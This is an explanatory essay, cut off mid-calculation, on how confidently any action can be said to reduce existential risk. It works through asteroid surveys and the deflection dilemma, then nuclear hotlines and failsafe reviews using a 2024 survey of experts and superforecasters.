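# Which actions would most clearly reduce existential risk, and how confident one can be in any list of them

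## What it means for an action to clearly reduce existential risk

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery or a lasting tyranny. Bostrom (2002) first formally defined the idea in *Existential Risks*, and a small academic field has since grown up around it. Its researchers study asteroid impacts, nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, and have proposed many actions that might make a catastrophe less likely.

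In *What actions would obviously decrease x-risk?*, Rose (2019) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, whether any action would obviously reduce existential risk. The question covered anything that individuals or groups could do the next day. Rose counted an action as "obviously" reducing risk if "you believe it with high probability, and you expect that belief to be uncontroversial". Rose also allowed for perfect coordination. For example, the United States or Russia might raise the risk by cutting only its own nuclear stockpile, but the two governments could agree to cut both, and that would count however unlikely the agreement.

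Readers offered about a dozen answers, among them seed banks, asteroid defence, faster vaccine development, easier communication between world leaders, and peace. Most drew a reply describing how the action could do harm. One reader, Ben West, thought it "pretty uncontroversially" likely that seed banks and work on emergency food reduce the risk of extinction. Another, Max Daniel, disputed that anyone can see this easily. Daniel did not claim that seed banks raise the risk, and was perhaps willing to believe that they lower it on balance. Rose's definition combines a belief about an action with a forecast of other people's opinions, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the other.

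### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons to reject the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, which is human extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry is premature extinction. Extinction also need not be a disaster if a successor species with as much intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced *Homo sapiens*.

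More seriously, extinction leaves out other outcomes that could be about as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced technology never returns, an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can never again support nearly as many people. Extinction risk is therefore only one part of existential risk, but Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the media have repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

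A global catastrophe is an event that kills many millions of people but from which humanity may recover. Cremer and Kemp give the loss of 10% of the world's population as a typical threshold, and most definitions cover the Black Death. Bostrom counted a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade among the horrors from which humanity could eventually recover. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can confidently distinguish global catastrophes from existential ones, because nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's long-run course. This difficulty does not prevent people from acting to reduce existential risk. Greaves observes that people living under a worldwide totalitarian regime could not be certain that it was permanent. Preventing such a takeover still lowers existential risk if the regime would probably last.

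An action can lower one of these risks without lowering another. A shelter that keeps several thousand people alive and able to rebuild would lower extinction risk while hardly changing the death toll of a global catastrophe. A stockpile of influenza drugs could save millions of lives in a pandemic that humanity would have survived anyway, with little effect on existential risk. Worldwide surveillance might lower extinction risk by stopping a small group from releasing an engineered disease, but it could also give a government the means to rule forever. Whether it lowered existential risk as a whole would depend on which effect was larger.

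Whether an action reduces existential risk sometimes depends on values. Bostrom's later definition ties humanity's potential to technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. Cremer and Kemp object that on this view a billion years of equitable, sustainable life without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, as does near-term extinction in a nuclear war. A permanent halt to technology would therefore be a disaster under this definition, though someone who rejects it might think the halt had saved humanity. There is wider agreement that premature extinction would be bad, but Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics, and some views that give great weight to suffering, do not clearly imply this.

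### The effect of an action

The effect of an action on existential risk is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(catastrophe if people take the action) − P(catastrophe if they do not)

A negative effect means the action lowers the risk. The effect's "sign" is its direction, regardless of size. If an action lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, its effect is −1 percentage point. Its relative risk, the risk with the action divided by the risk without it, is 0.8, which means the action cuts the risk by a fifth.

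These probabilities express what people have reason to believe at the time. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but given what was known then, the test carried an existential risk. Learning more can likewise change whether an action counts as reducing or increasing risk.

To call an action clearly good can mean that it will probably help, that it lowers risk on average, or that it beats the best available alternative. The first two can come apart. Take an action with an 80% chance of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point and a 20% chance of raising it by 5. Its average effect is

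0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+5) = +0.2 percentage points

so the action will probably help and yet raises expected risk. The chance of success would have to exceed five in six, about 83%, before the average came out favourable; alternatively, with the chance held at 80%, the possible harm would have to stay below 4 points. High confidence that an action will help is therefore not enough without some idea of how bad the less likely outcome could be. The formula for the effect already includes this averaging, since a probability of catastrophe has to take in every way that events might go.

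The longest argument under Rose's question was about comparing actions with their alternatives. Daniel objected that seed banks might divert attention and funding from more effective measures. West replied that if this counted against an action, basically nothing would be obviously good, and Daniel tentatively accepted that conclusion. A user called Khorton suggested looking first for actions that are better than doing nothing and ranking them afterwards, since "optimal" was too high a bar to start with.

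Daniel then explained that the objection also applies when the action is compared with doing nothing. Suppose nobody builds a seed bank, a journalist writes an article deploring the lack of them, and a reader who had planned to become an astronaut spends a career setting up two. Building the first bank would have prevented the article, and so the other two banks. Daniel called the story highly unlikely, and it is, but it shows that "diverting funds" can mean two things. One is that a donor could have spent the money better, in which case the action may still lower risk compared with inaction. The other is that the action causes other people to do less, which is part of the action's effect and can mean that it increases risk overall.

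### How much of the total risk an action touches

An action may have a reliable effect on one danger and make almost no difference to humanity's overall prospects. If the dangers are independent, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from each is r₁, r₂ and so on, humanity has to survive all of them, and its total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

If three illustrative causes carry risks of 10%, 3% and 0.01%, the total risk is about 12.71%. The table compares eliminating the smallest risk with partly reducing the largest.

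| Action | Total risk | Reduction in percentage points | Relative risk, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.709% | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the 0.01% cause | 12.700% | 0.009 | 0.9993 |
| Halve the 10% cause | 7.859% | 4.85 | 0.618 |

Halving the largest cause lowers total risk over 500 times as much as eliminating the smallest, so the surest action on a list may matter least. It can even reduce risk less, on average, than a doubtful one. Few people would find an action obviously good if it had a 60% chance of cutting the 10% cause by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. But on average it lowers the total by about 0.19 points, about 22 times as much as eliminating the smallest cause with certainty.

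Because the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, adding a percentage point to one of those chances helps most where survival is least likely. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths worked out the best way to divide a budget among such risks and compared it with the choices of 2,072 experimental participants. The participants responded sensibly to how far money could reduce each risk, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and rewording the problem in terms of survival did not correct this. The effect of multiplication is large when the risks are extreme. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, whereas raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. The effect is slight for risks as small as those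 in the table, where taking a point off the 10% cause lowers the total by 0.97 points and taking a point off the 3% cause lowers it by 0.90.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that existential catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity. According to *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, any comparison of particular risks by their share of the total assumes this. The second, that the risks are independent, is more doubtful. Cremer and Kemp argue that hazards interact with each other and with weaknesses in society. For example, if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption interrupted a scheme to cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere for long enough, rapid warming would add to the first disaster. When one danger increases another, acting against the first reduces total risk by more than its own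 term in the formula suggests.

### How an action can backfire

An action backfires when people mean it to lower existential risk and it raises it. The main ways are these:

- Dual use: a technology or finding that people develop for protection also gives someone the means to do harm.
- False security: people who feel protected take more risks or prepare less.
- Crowding out: the action draws money, attention or talent away from efforts that would have done more.
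- Provocation: a rival sees the protective measure as a threat and arms against it.
- Bad timing: the action comes too early or too late, and does harm that the same action at another time would not.
- Another risk: the action lowers the danger it targets and raises a different one.

Several of Rose's respondents gave examples. Raising the status of biological security would attract talented people, but Daniel replied that it could also make the dangers of biological weapons better known to people who want to use them. One reader wished that Pakistan had no nuclear weapons. Daniel answered that this would change relations among India, China and the United States, and that the net effect would be hard to estimate. Alex Lintz, playing devil's advocate, suggested that peace now might have drawbacks later, because major wars have been among the few events to reduce inequality and one of them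 led to the United Nations. Lintz still thought peace was probably good on balance.

Stories like these are easy to invent, so having one doesn't show whether an action raises or lowers the risk. That depends on how probable and how large the bad outcome is, as in the 80% example. For some backfires, though, there is historical evidence. Cremer and Kemp complain that existential risk researchers neglect "response risks", the dangers created by measures against a danger, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes in its assessments. They point to emergency powers, which governments have often kept and extended after the emergency. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that invoked more emergency provisions saw more deaths, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. This correlation cannot prove that the powers caused the deaths,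 but it is better evidence than a thought experiment.

### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 because he doubted that bans could be complete. If a technology is commercially valuable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories, someone will probably build it. A single breach of a ban could be fatal if the weapon copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders have more control over when a technology arrives than over whether it is ever built. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

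Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, uses a historical example to show why the order of inventions matters. Nothing about vaccines required them to come after long sea voyages, and had they come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that struck the New World. Protective inventions can alter a dangerous technology, defend against it, or replace it. Permissive action links alter nuclear weapons by adding locks that prevent unauthorised use, though the American military was slow to install them and may have set the codes to all zeros. New encryption methods defend against future quantum computers that could break today's codes, if the methods arrive first. Solar power replaces fossil fuels, and the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped.

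In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) also take low-emission energy as their model and extend the approach to emerging technologies. Their published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), names synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as areas where the approach could apply.

Speeding up a protective technology has a practical advantage over stopping a dangerous one, because it does not need everybody's consent. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. The same effect makes a beneficial project more likely to go ahead, since only one funder has to see its value.

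All this assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, and they often fail. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim expected his machine gun to make war impossible, and that Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated that work and used it to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, as with a nuclear bomb's energy, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

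Cremer and Kemp also ask why carefully speeding up some technologies and slowing down others should be more feasible than an outright ban. They cite the 1970s convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. Sandberg also counts it among the more successful restrictions. He reviews attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and concludes that none was completely effective, but that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. On that evidence, the choice between banning a technology and changing the order in which technologies are developed depends on the technology. Bans fail most often when an invention is cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted, and an early defence is also most valuable in those cases.

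### Four questions for any proposed action

1. Does the action lower the risk it targets? A plausible mechanism is a start, but evidence that the action has worked, or that its parts have, counts for more.
2. How could it backfire? The answer needs a probability and a size as well as a story.
3. Do people who otherwise disagree accept it? Agreement among like-minded people is weak evidence, and Cremer and Kemp describe a field concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with analytic moral philosophers dominant at its highest levels.
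4. How much of the total risk does it touch? An action can pass every other test and still leave humanity's chances almost exactly where they were.

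## Finding asteroids and building the means to deflect them

One answer to Rose's question proposed a system to protect the Earth from large asteroids. A user called Linch said it was the only answer on the page that inspired even moderate confidence, but regretted that its expected value was so low. In August 2021 Linch withdrew the endorsement and judged the expected effect more likely negative than positive. The proposal covers both finding asteroids and being able to deflect them, and the reply that helped to change Linch's mind was about deflecting them.

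### The size of the danger

Large asteroids hit the Earth far less often than small ones. *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), a National Academies survey of planetary science, gives an interval of 50 to 100 years between impacts of objects about 20 metres across, like the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013. For objects about 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, the average interval is 100 million years.

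The objects that matter most for humanity lie between these. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of roughly 1.5 kilometres. An impact of that size would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to darken and cool most of the planet, stop agriculture for a time and probably kill more than a billion people. The paper estimates that such impacts happen about once every 500,000 years on average, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Averaged over time, that comes to about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from tobacco at the time.

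Humanity might well recover from an impact that killed a billion people, so the existential risk is smaller than the risk of such an impact. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets together, and 1 in 6 from all causes. On these estimates, even preventing every impact would barely reduce the total.

### What surveys have achieved

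When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across that crossed the Earth's orbit, out of an estimated 2,000. A team under David Morrison of NASA had proposed a survey called Spaceguard, which would use six telescopes around the world to find more than 95% of them within 30 years for $300 million. Astronomers have since come close to that goal by other means, and have learned that there are fewer such asteroids than they thought. Ord reports that they had found about 95% of an estimated 920 between 1 and 10 kilometres across. The chance that one will strike is about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but about 1 in 120,000 in the coming century because none of the known ones is on course to hit.

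That twentyfold fall reflects what astronomers have learned, since looking at an asteroid does not move it. Suppose the chance of an impact this century is 1 in 5,000 and astronomers carry out a perfect survey. In 4,999 cases out of 5,000, they would find nothing and the estimate would drop to zero. In the remaining case, they would find an asteroid on course to hit Earth and the estimate would rise to one. The average is still 1 in 5,000. A survey therefore reduces risk only because people can respond to bad news by storing food, evacuating a region or deflecting the asteroid. Good news is also valuable, because governments can then spend their money on something else.

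Smaller asteroids are much less well mapped. About 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 140 metres, which is big enough to devastate a region, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. Many are as dark as charcoal or stay close to the Sun in the sky, where telescopes on the ground cannot look. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find them by the heat they give off. It will observe from 1.5 million kilometres away from the Earth for at least five years. Comparing two infrared wavelengths will let astronomers work out each object's temperature and, from that, its size. In May 2026 the spacecraft was being assembled and tested, with launch no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). In October NASA (2026) announced that the spacecraft's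 sunshade was ready.

### 2024 YR4 and the behaviour of early estimates

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. NASA's estimate of its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of that size. Within a week the estimate had fallen to about 0.004%.

Both the rise and the fall were correct responses to better observations. A few weeks of observations can only narrow the asteroid's position on the day in question to a long stretch of space. If that stretch includes the Earth and is 100 Earth-widths long, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations might shorten it to 50 Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still inside, the chance doubles to 2%. The chance keeps rising as the stretch shortens, until the stretch no longer includes the Earth and the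 chance falls to almost zero. Most alarms will follow this course, since asteroids given a 3% chance of impact should miss 97 times out of 100.

Sagan and Ostro expected episodes like this. They warned that a full survey would reveal thousands of near misses before it found one real threat, and that a frightened public might demand defences against objects that were never going to hit. They also pointed out that an inventory of asteroids would help anyone who wanted to turn one into a weapon. They still supported the survey as a reasonable and cost-effective precaution. Both worries depend on somebody building a powerful deflection system, so they are weak objections to surveys alone. Because even the best-known critics of asteroid deflection support surveys, surveys come about as close as any action can to Rose's standard of an uncontroversial reduction in risk. But the reduction is very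 small, and the search for large asteroids has already made most of the contribution it could.

### How a small push moves an asteroid

The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on a collision course will usually miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late. A push along its direction of travel can bring this about. A forward push puts the asteroid into a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, and a backward push does the opposite. For a roughly circular orbit with speed v and period P, a small change in speed Δv changes the period by

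ΔP = 3P × Δv / v

The delay builds up with every orbit. After a time t the asteroid is out of place by a distance of about

D = 3 × Δv × t

Changing an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second ten years before a predicted impact moves it about 9,500 kilometres off course by the impact date, one and a half times the Earth's radius. The same change made one year before moves it only a tenth as far, which is why early discovery matters so much.

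NASA tested the method on 26 September 2022, when its half-tonne DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is a moonlet 151 metres across that circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. One circuit took only 11 hours and 55 minutes, so telescopes on Earth could soon measure any change. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) reports that the impact shortened the circuit by about 33 minutes, give or take one. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (Lea, 2026) gives the change in speed as about 2.7 millimetres per second. This is consistent with the formula, since 33 minutes is 4.6% of the period, which implies a change of about 1.5% in an orbital speed of a little over 17 centimetres per second. According to Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid*, NASA later reported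 that the collision had also altered the pair's orbit around the Sun.

The shift was much greater than predicted. Debris flying off the surface acts like the exhaust of a rocket and adds to the push. Engineers describe the total with a factor called beta:

β = (asteroid's mass × its change in speed) / (spacecraft's mass × its impact speed)

If the impact ejected no debris, β would be 1. To calculate β for Dimorphos, scientists need the moonlet's mass, so the European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to measure it. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that Hera's first close images show a crater as wide as Dimorphos itself, with the other regions looking much as they did before. This contradicts simulations published in 2024, which suggested that DART had reshaped the whole body and left no crater. Dimorphos is tumbling,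 and hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround it and the asteroid it orbits.

DART showed that people can hit a small asteroid and change its course, but deflecting an asteroid large enough that it could end civilisation would take much more force. If its speed changed by 2.7 millimetres per second, an asteroid the size of Dimorphos, which DART hit, would take about 25 years to move one Earth radius off course. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density has about 290 times the mass, so the same collision would take over 7,000 years to move it that far. Doing so in a few decades would take hundreds of such impacts, much heavier spacecraft or nuclear explosions.

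### The deflection dilemma

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may be able to push another one towards it. The idea goes back at least to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, but Carl Sagan made it famous. Because of this risk, he and Ostro argued for searching the sky now and building no deflection system until the search finds a threat.

They argued that waiting to build a deflection system adds almost no risk, because large impacts are hundreds of thousands of years apart and a survey would probably give decades or centuries of warning. Later technology should also be cheaper and safer. A system built early, however, could be misused from the first day. They calculated with two colleagues that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. They thought deterrence might not prevent this because some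 rulers do not care whether their own people survive, and they cited Hitler's orders in 1945 to destroy what Germans would need to live.

They made a partial exception for comets from the outer solar system, which may account for up to a quarter of the serious danger. Because these comets arrive with only months of warning, waiting for a threat to appear would not work. But they thought civilisation could not afford an adequate defence, and that such a defence would create even less acceptable risks.

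Ben Harack, whose reply helped to change Linch's mind, summarised *The Deflection Dilemma* (1994), a chapter by Sagan, Ostro, Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan. According to his summary, there would be about 100 opportunities to misuse a system able to change an asteroid's speed by about 1 metre per second for every occasion to defend the Earth with it.

A rough calculation supports this. Seen from an approaching asteroid, the Earth is a disc of radius R. A push along the orbit slides the asteroid's arrival point up to a distance D in either direction, so an attacker could use any asteroid due to pass through a strip 2R wide and 2D long. The ratio of these asteroids to the ones that would hit anyway is

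(2R × 2D) / πR² = 4D / πR

A push of 1 metre per second five years ahead gives a D of about 470,000 kilometres and a ratio of about 95, so the figure of 100 is reasonable for a lead time of around five years. The ratio changes with lead time, to about 190 with ten years and about 19 with one. A push as weak as DART's, made ten years ahead, gives about one opportunity for every two natural impacts, but it would also fail to prevent many of those impacts.

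Sagan and Ostro's other article implies a far higher ratio of opportunities for misuse to natural catastrophes. They estimated that for every 100 known asteroids, about one per century would pass close enough for someone to deflect it into the Earth. A complete list of 2,000 would therefore offer 20 opportunities a century. Since the chance of a natural catastrophe is 1 in 5,000 per century, there would be 100,000 opportunities for each natural catastrophe. They seem to have had in mind longer preparation and repeated explosions, as with 1991 OA, which would have given an attacker more than 70 years.

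### How unlikely misuse would have to be

A deflection system lowers total risk if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is smaller than the chance that it prevents one. If nobody had yet searched for large asteroids and the system could stop all of them, it would break even at a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophic misuse per century. If there were 100 opportunities for misuse for each natural impact, people would have to pass up at least 99% of them to avoid raising total risk.

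Surveys make it harder for a deflection system to reduce overall risk. Once astronomers have ruled out 95% of large asteroids as threats, the system can protect only against the remaining 5%, so the break-even chance of misuse falls to 1 in 100,000 per century. The number of opportunities for misuse stays the same, because an attacker could redirect a known asteroid that would otherwise miss Earth. There are now 2,000 such opportunities for each natural impact, and people would have to pass up all but 1 in 2,000 for the system to break even. If nine in ten of the undiscovered threats would also come with enough warning to build a system from scratch, having one ready in advance would help only with the remaining tenth, and misuse would have to be less likely than 1 in a million per century.

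These figures don't include comets or the smaller asteroids that could destroy a city or a region. Protecting against regional disasters is a good reason to develop deflection, though it has little to do with existential risk.

Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 for an event that has never happened. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of someone misusing deflection technology was unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural impact. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be the bigger risk, which is consistent because the natural risk is now so low.

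### Replies to the dilemma

Ord suggests that some deflection methods are safer than others, and that nuclear explosions may be the best to develop because they can knock an asteroid off course but are too imprecise to drop it on a chosen country. This reduces the concern about misuse in a war between states. It offers less protection against an attacker who wants to kill everyone, since the asteroid could then hit anywhere on Earth, and nuclear explosions were the method that worried Sagan and Ostro most. The reader who quoted Ord also wondered whether more explosives, and better means of delivering them, might create dangers unrelated to asteroids.

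*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, makes a broader case against the dilemma: making an asteroid hit Earth takes more precision than making it miss. In the example above, an attacker who moves an asteroid by 74 Earth radii must get the push right to within about 1.4%. DART's effect on Dimorphos differed from the forecast by far more than that. Sagan and Ostro knew that a single explosion would be too unpredictable and expected anyone moving an asteroid to "herd" it with several, checking its path after each. Herding makes an attack possible, but the attack would take longer and be easier to notice.

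Asteroids would also be poor weapons. An attacker could use each one only once, would have to wait for a suitable object, and could not easily hide it during the months or years before it arrived. Other countries could push it away again if they had their own deflection systems, but somebody could misuse those systems too. The most persuasive argument is that a group able to redirect a large asteroid could make biological or nuclear weapons more cheaply. If such a group would attack anyway, the deflection system adds little to the total risk, which rises only through attacks that would not otherwise have happened. But Founders Pledge expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could bombard the Earth without harming itself.

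Harack favours international control. He and a colleague, Kyle Laskowski, concluded that ungoverned asteroid technology would expose humanity to existential risk and that governance could reduce this risk to "essentially zero". Founders Pledge lists options such as leaving deflection to international consortia or requiring countries to share the exact paths of the asteroids they move. The small number of capable states should help. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) counted only five countries and the European Space Agency as able to launch interplanetary missions. But Sagan and Ostro dismissed control by the United Nations as wildly unrealistic in the politics of their time. The risk would also have to be less than about 1 in 100,000 per century to count as "essentially zero", and no arms control agreement has a long enough record to justify that much confidence.

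The replies weaken the dilemma but don't resolve it, and how much they weaken it depends on what people build. Tests like DART give almost nobody the power to cause a global catastrophe, and engineers learn things from them that would be hard to learn in an emergency. Hera's first close look at the result, for example, came four years after the collision. Such tests probably lower the risk of regional disasters but barely change existential risk. A permanent system able to move kilometre-wide asteroids at short notice, by contrast, would guard against a danger that surveys have already shown to be tiny, and it would be worth building only if the chance of misuse were too small for anyone to verify. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait before building such a system still looks right until astronomers find a large asteroid on a collision course.

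## Crisis hotlines, failsafe reviews and smaller nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons are ready for use today, so governments cannot wait for a threat to appear, as Sagan and Ostro advised them to do before building an asteroid defence. Two ideas for making nuclear war less likely or less destructive came up in the discussion of Rose's question. One reader wanted world leaders to talk more easily and less formally, as on the "Red Phone" between Washington and Moscow. Rose gave joint cuts in the American and Russian stockpiles as an example and wondered whether they would count as obviously good. Nobody estimated how much either idea would help.

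In 2024 two organisations collected such estimates: the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, and Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

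### The 2024 survey

Experts qualified if they had five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. The researchers asked candidates to name two people who would largely share their views and two who would not, in order to find experts who disagreed. Most of the experts still came from universities and think tanks, and few had direct experience in Russia, China or the Koreas. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August.

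Williams and colleagues define a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of one by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1% to 18.5%. Those with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those with low estimates noted that there had been no nuclear attack since 1945, and argued that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

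The second questionnaire covered policies, and participants had to count only what a policy would cause. For example, if Russia and the United States signed a treaty because their relations had already improved, participants were to leave that improvement out of their estimates.

All participants assessed six general policies. Under the first, every nuclear-armed state would ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Under the second, seven of those states would sign a treaty to stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Under the third, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend high-risk uses. The fourth would end the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. The last two were a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews.

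The table gives the median relative risk for each policy and the percentages of participants who thought the policy would lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it.

| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Experts: lower / no change / raise | Superforecasters: lower / no change / raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 89 / 11 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
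| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 | 0.90 | 78 / 22 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| AI risk assessment and moratorium | 0.80 | 0.93 | 78 / 22 / 0 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
| Test ban treaty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 68 / 32 / 0 |
| End of the president's sole authority | 0.90 | 0.97 | 64 / 28 / 8 | 62 / 27 / 11 |
| Treaty on material for weapons | 0.91 | 0.97 | 58 / 42 / 0 | 65 / 35 / 0 |
| All six together | 0.50 | 0.58 | 93 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

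Participants agreed far more on whether these policies would raise or lower the risk than on the size of the change. Nobody thought a communications network would raise the risk, but the middle half of the experts' estimates of the reduction ranged from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points. Ending the president's sole authority was the only single policy that anyone expected to do harm. The participants who expected harm argued that the United States would react more slowly in a crisis and that its threats would become less credible.

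If the six policies worked independently, their combined relative risk would be about 0.35, the product of the experts' median figures. The median expert expected a smaller reduction, to 0.5, perhaps because the policies overlap. A government that has fixed its false alarms, for example, has less need of a hotline to explain them. The superforecasters' answers don't fit this explanation, since their figures multiply to 0.64 but their median for the whole set was 0.58, a larger reduction. The product of medians need not equal the median for the whole set, so neither gap is strong evidence about whether the policies overlap.

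The zeros in the table deserve some caution. The figures for the network come from 96 of the 109 experts who completed the second questionnaire. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned towards "dovish" policies and included few that would appeal to experts who think stronger arsenals keep the peace. The most experienced experts tended to expect less from the policies.

### How a hotline could fail

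The proposed network would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, in pairs or in groups, over encrypted lines that could withstand physical damage and cyberattack. Existing hotlines link pairs of adversaries. Many participants cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence that leaders need to reach each other quickly. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and their governments set up the first hotline the following year.

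On the forum, Max Daniel objected that easier communication gives leaders more opportunities for rash decisions and premature messages. It can also leave them less time to decide, and a malicious person might misuse the equipment. Some of the survey's participants worried that governments might use the network to mislead or confuse each other. Others doubted that governments would use it, since some have not used the hotlines they already have. Others pointed out that it does nothing about the disputes that lead to war.

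If governments ignore the network, or it does nothing to resolve their disputes, it helps less than its supporters hope but hardly raises the risk. Rash or deceptive messages could raise it. Encryption makes it harder for an outsider to forge a message, though it cannot stop a leader from lying. However, leaders can already deceive rivals or threaten them on impulse by telephone, on television or online, so the network adds little to that danger. Daniel's point about time is harder to answer, because a leader whom others can reach in seconds may feel obliged to reply before advisers have checked the facts. Rules for using the network might help, and Williams and colleagues suggest future research on how it would operate and how to overcome distrust between leaders.

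Recent evidence suggests that governments close such channels when relations are bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia suspended their high-level military dialogue in 2021 and agreed to restore it only in February 2026. They lacked that link for the first four years of the full-scale war in Ukraine. This makes the experts' median cut of 25% look optimistic, but it doesn't suggest that having the link would have been dangerous.

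The research organisation Rethink Priorities also judged, in a rough review, that hotlines between all nuclear powers would moderately reduce nuclear risk. Its researchers say they produced the review quickly, so it adds only a little to the survey's evidence. The hotline network comes close to Rose's standard if we consider only whether it would help or harm, because people who knew how it could go wrong still expected it to help or, at worst, make no difference.

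### Failsafe reviews

In a failsafe review, a government looks for ways its nuclear weapons could explode by accident or its leaders could wrongly believe they were under attack. It examines false alarms, technical faults and human error, then plans how to reduce them. The survey's version loosely follows a review the United States announced in 2022. A government can make most of the improvements alone and without giving up any weapons. Participants who thought the policy had a good chance of adoption called it low-risk and relatively uncontroversial, though others doubted that North Korea or Israel would take part.

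Sceptics replied that nuclear-armed states already review their systems, and that accidents account for little of the danger. The survey's own figures allow a rough check on the second point. The median expert saw a 1.3% chance that, before 2030, a government would launch nuclear weapons because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Such a launch would triple the median expert's estimate of catastrophe, from 5% to about 15%. The risk from mistaken launches before 2030 is then about

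1.3% × 15% ≈ 0.2 percentage points

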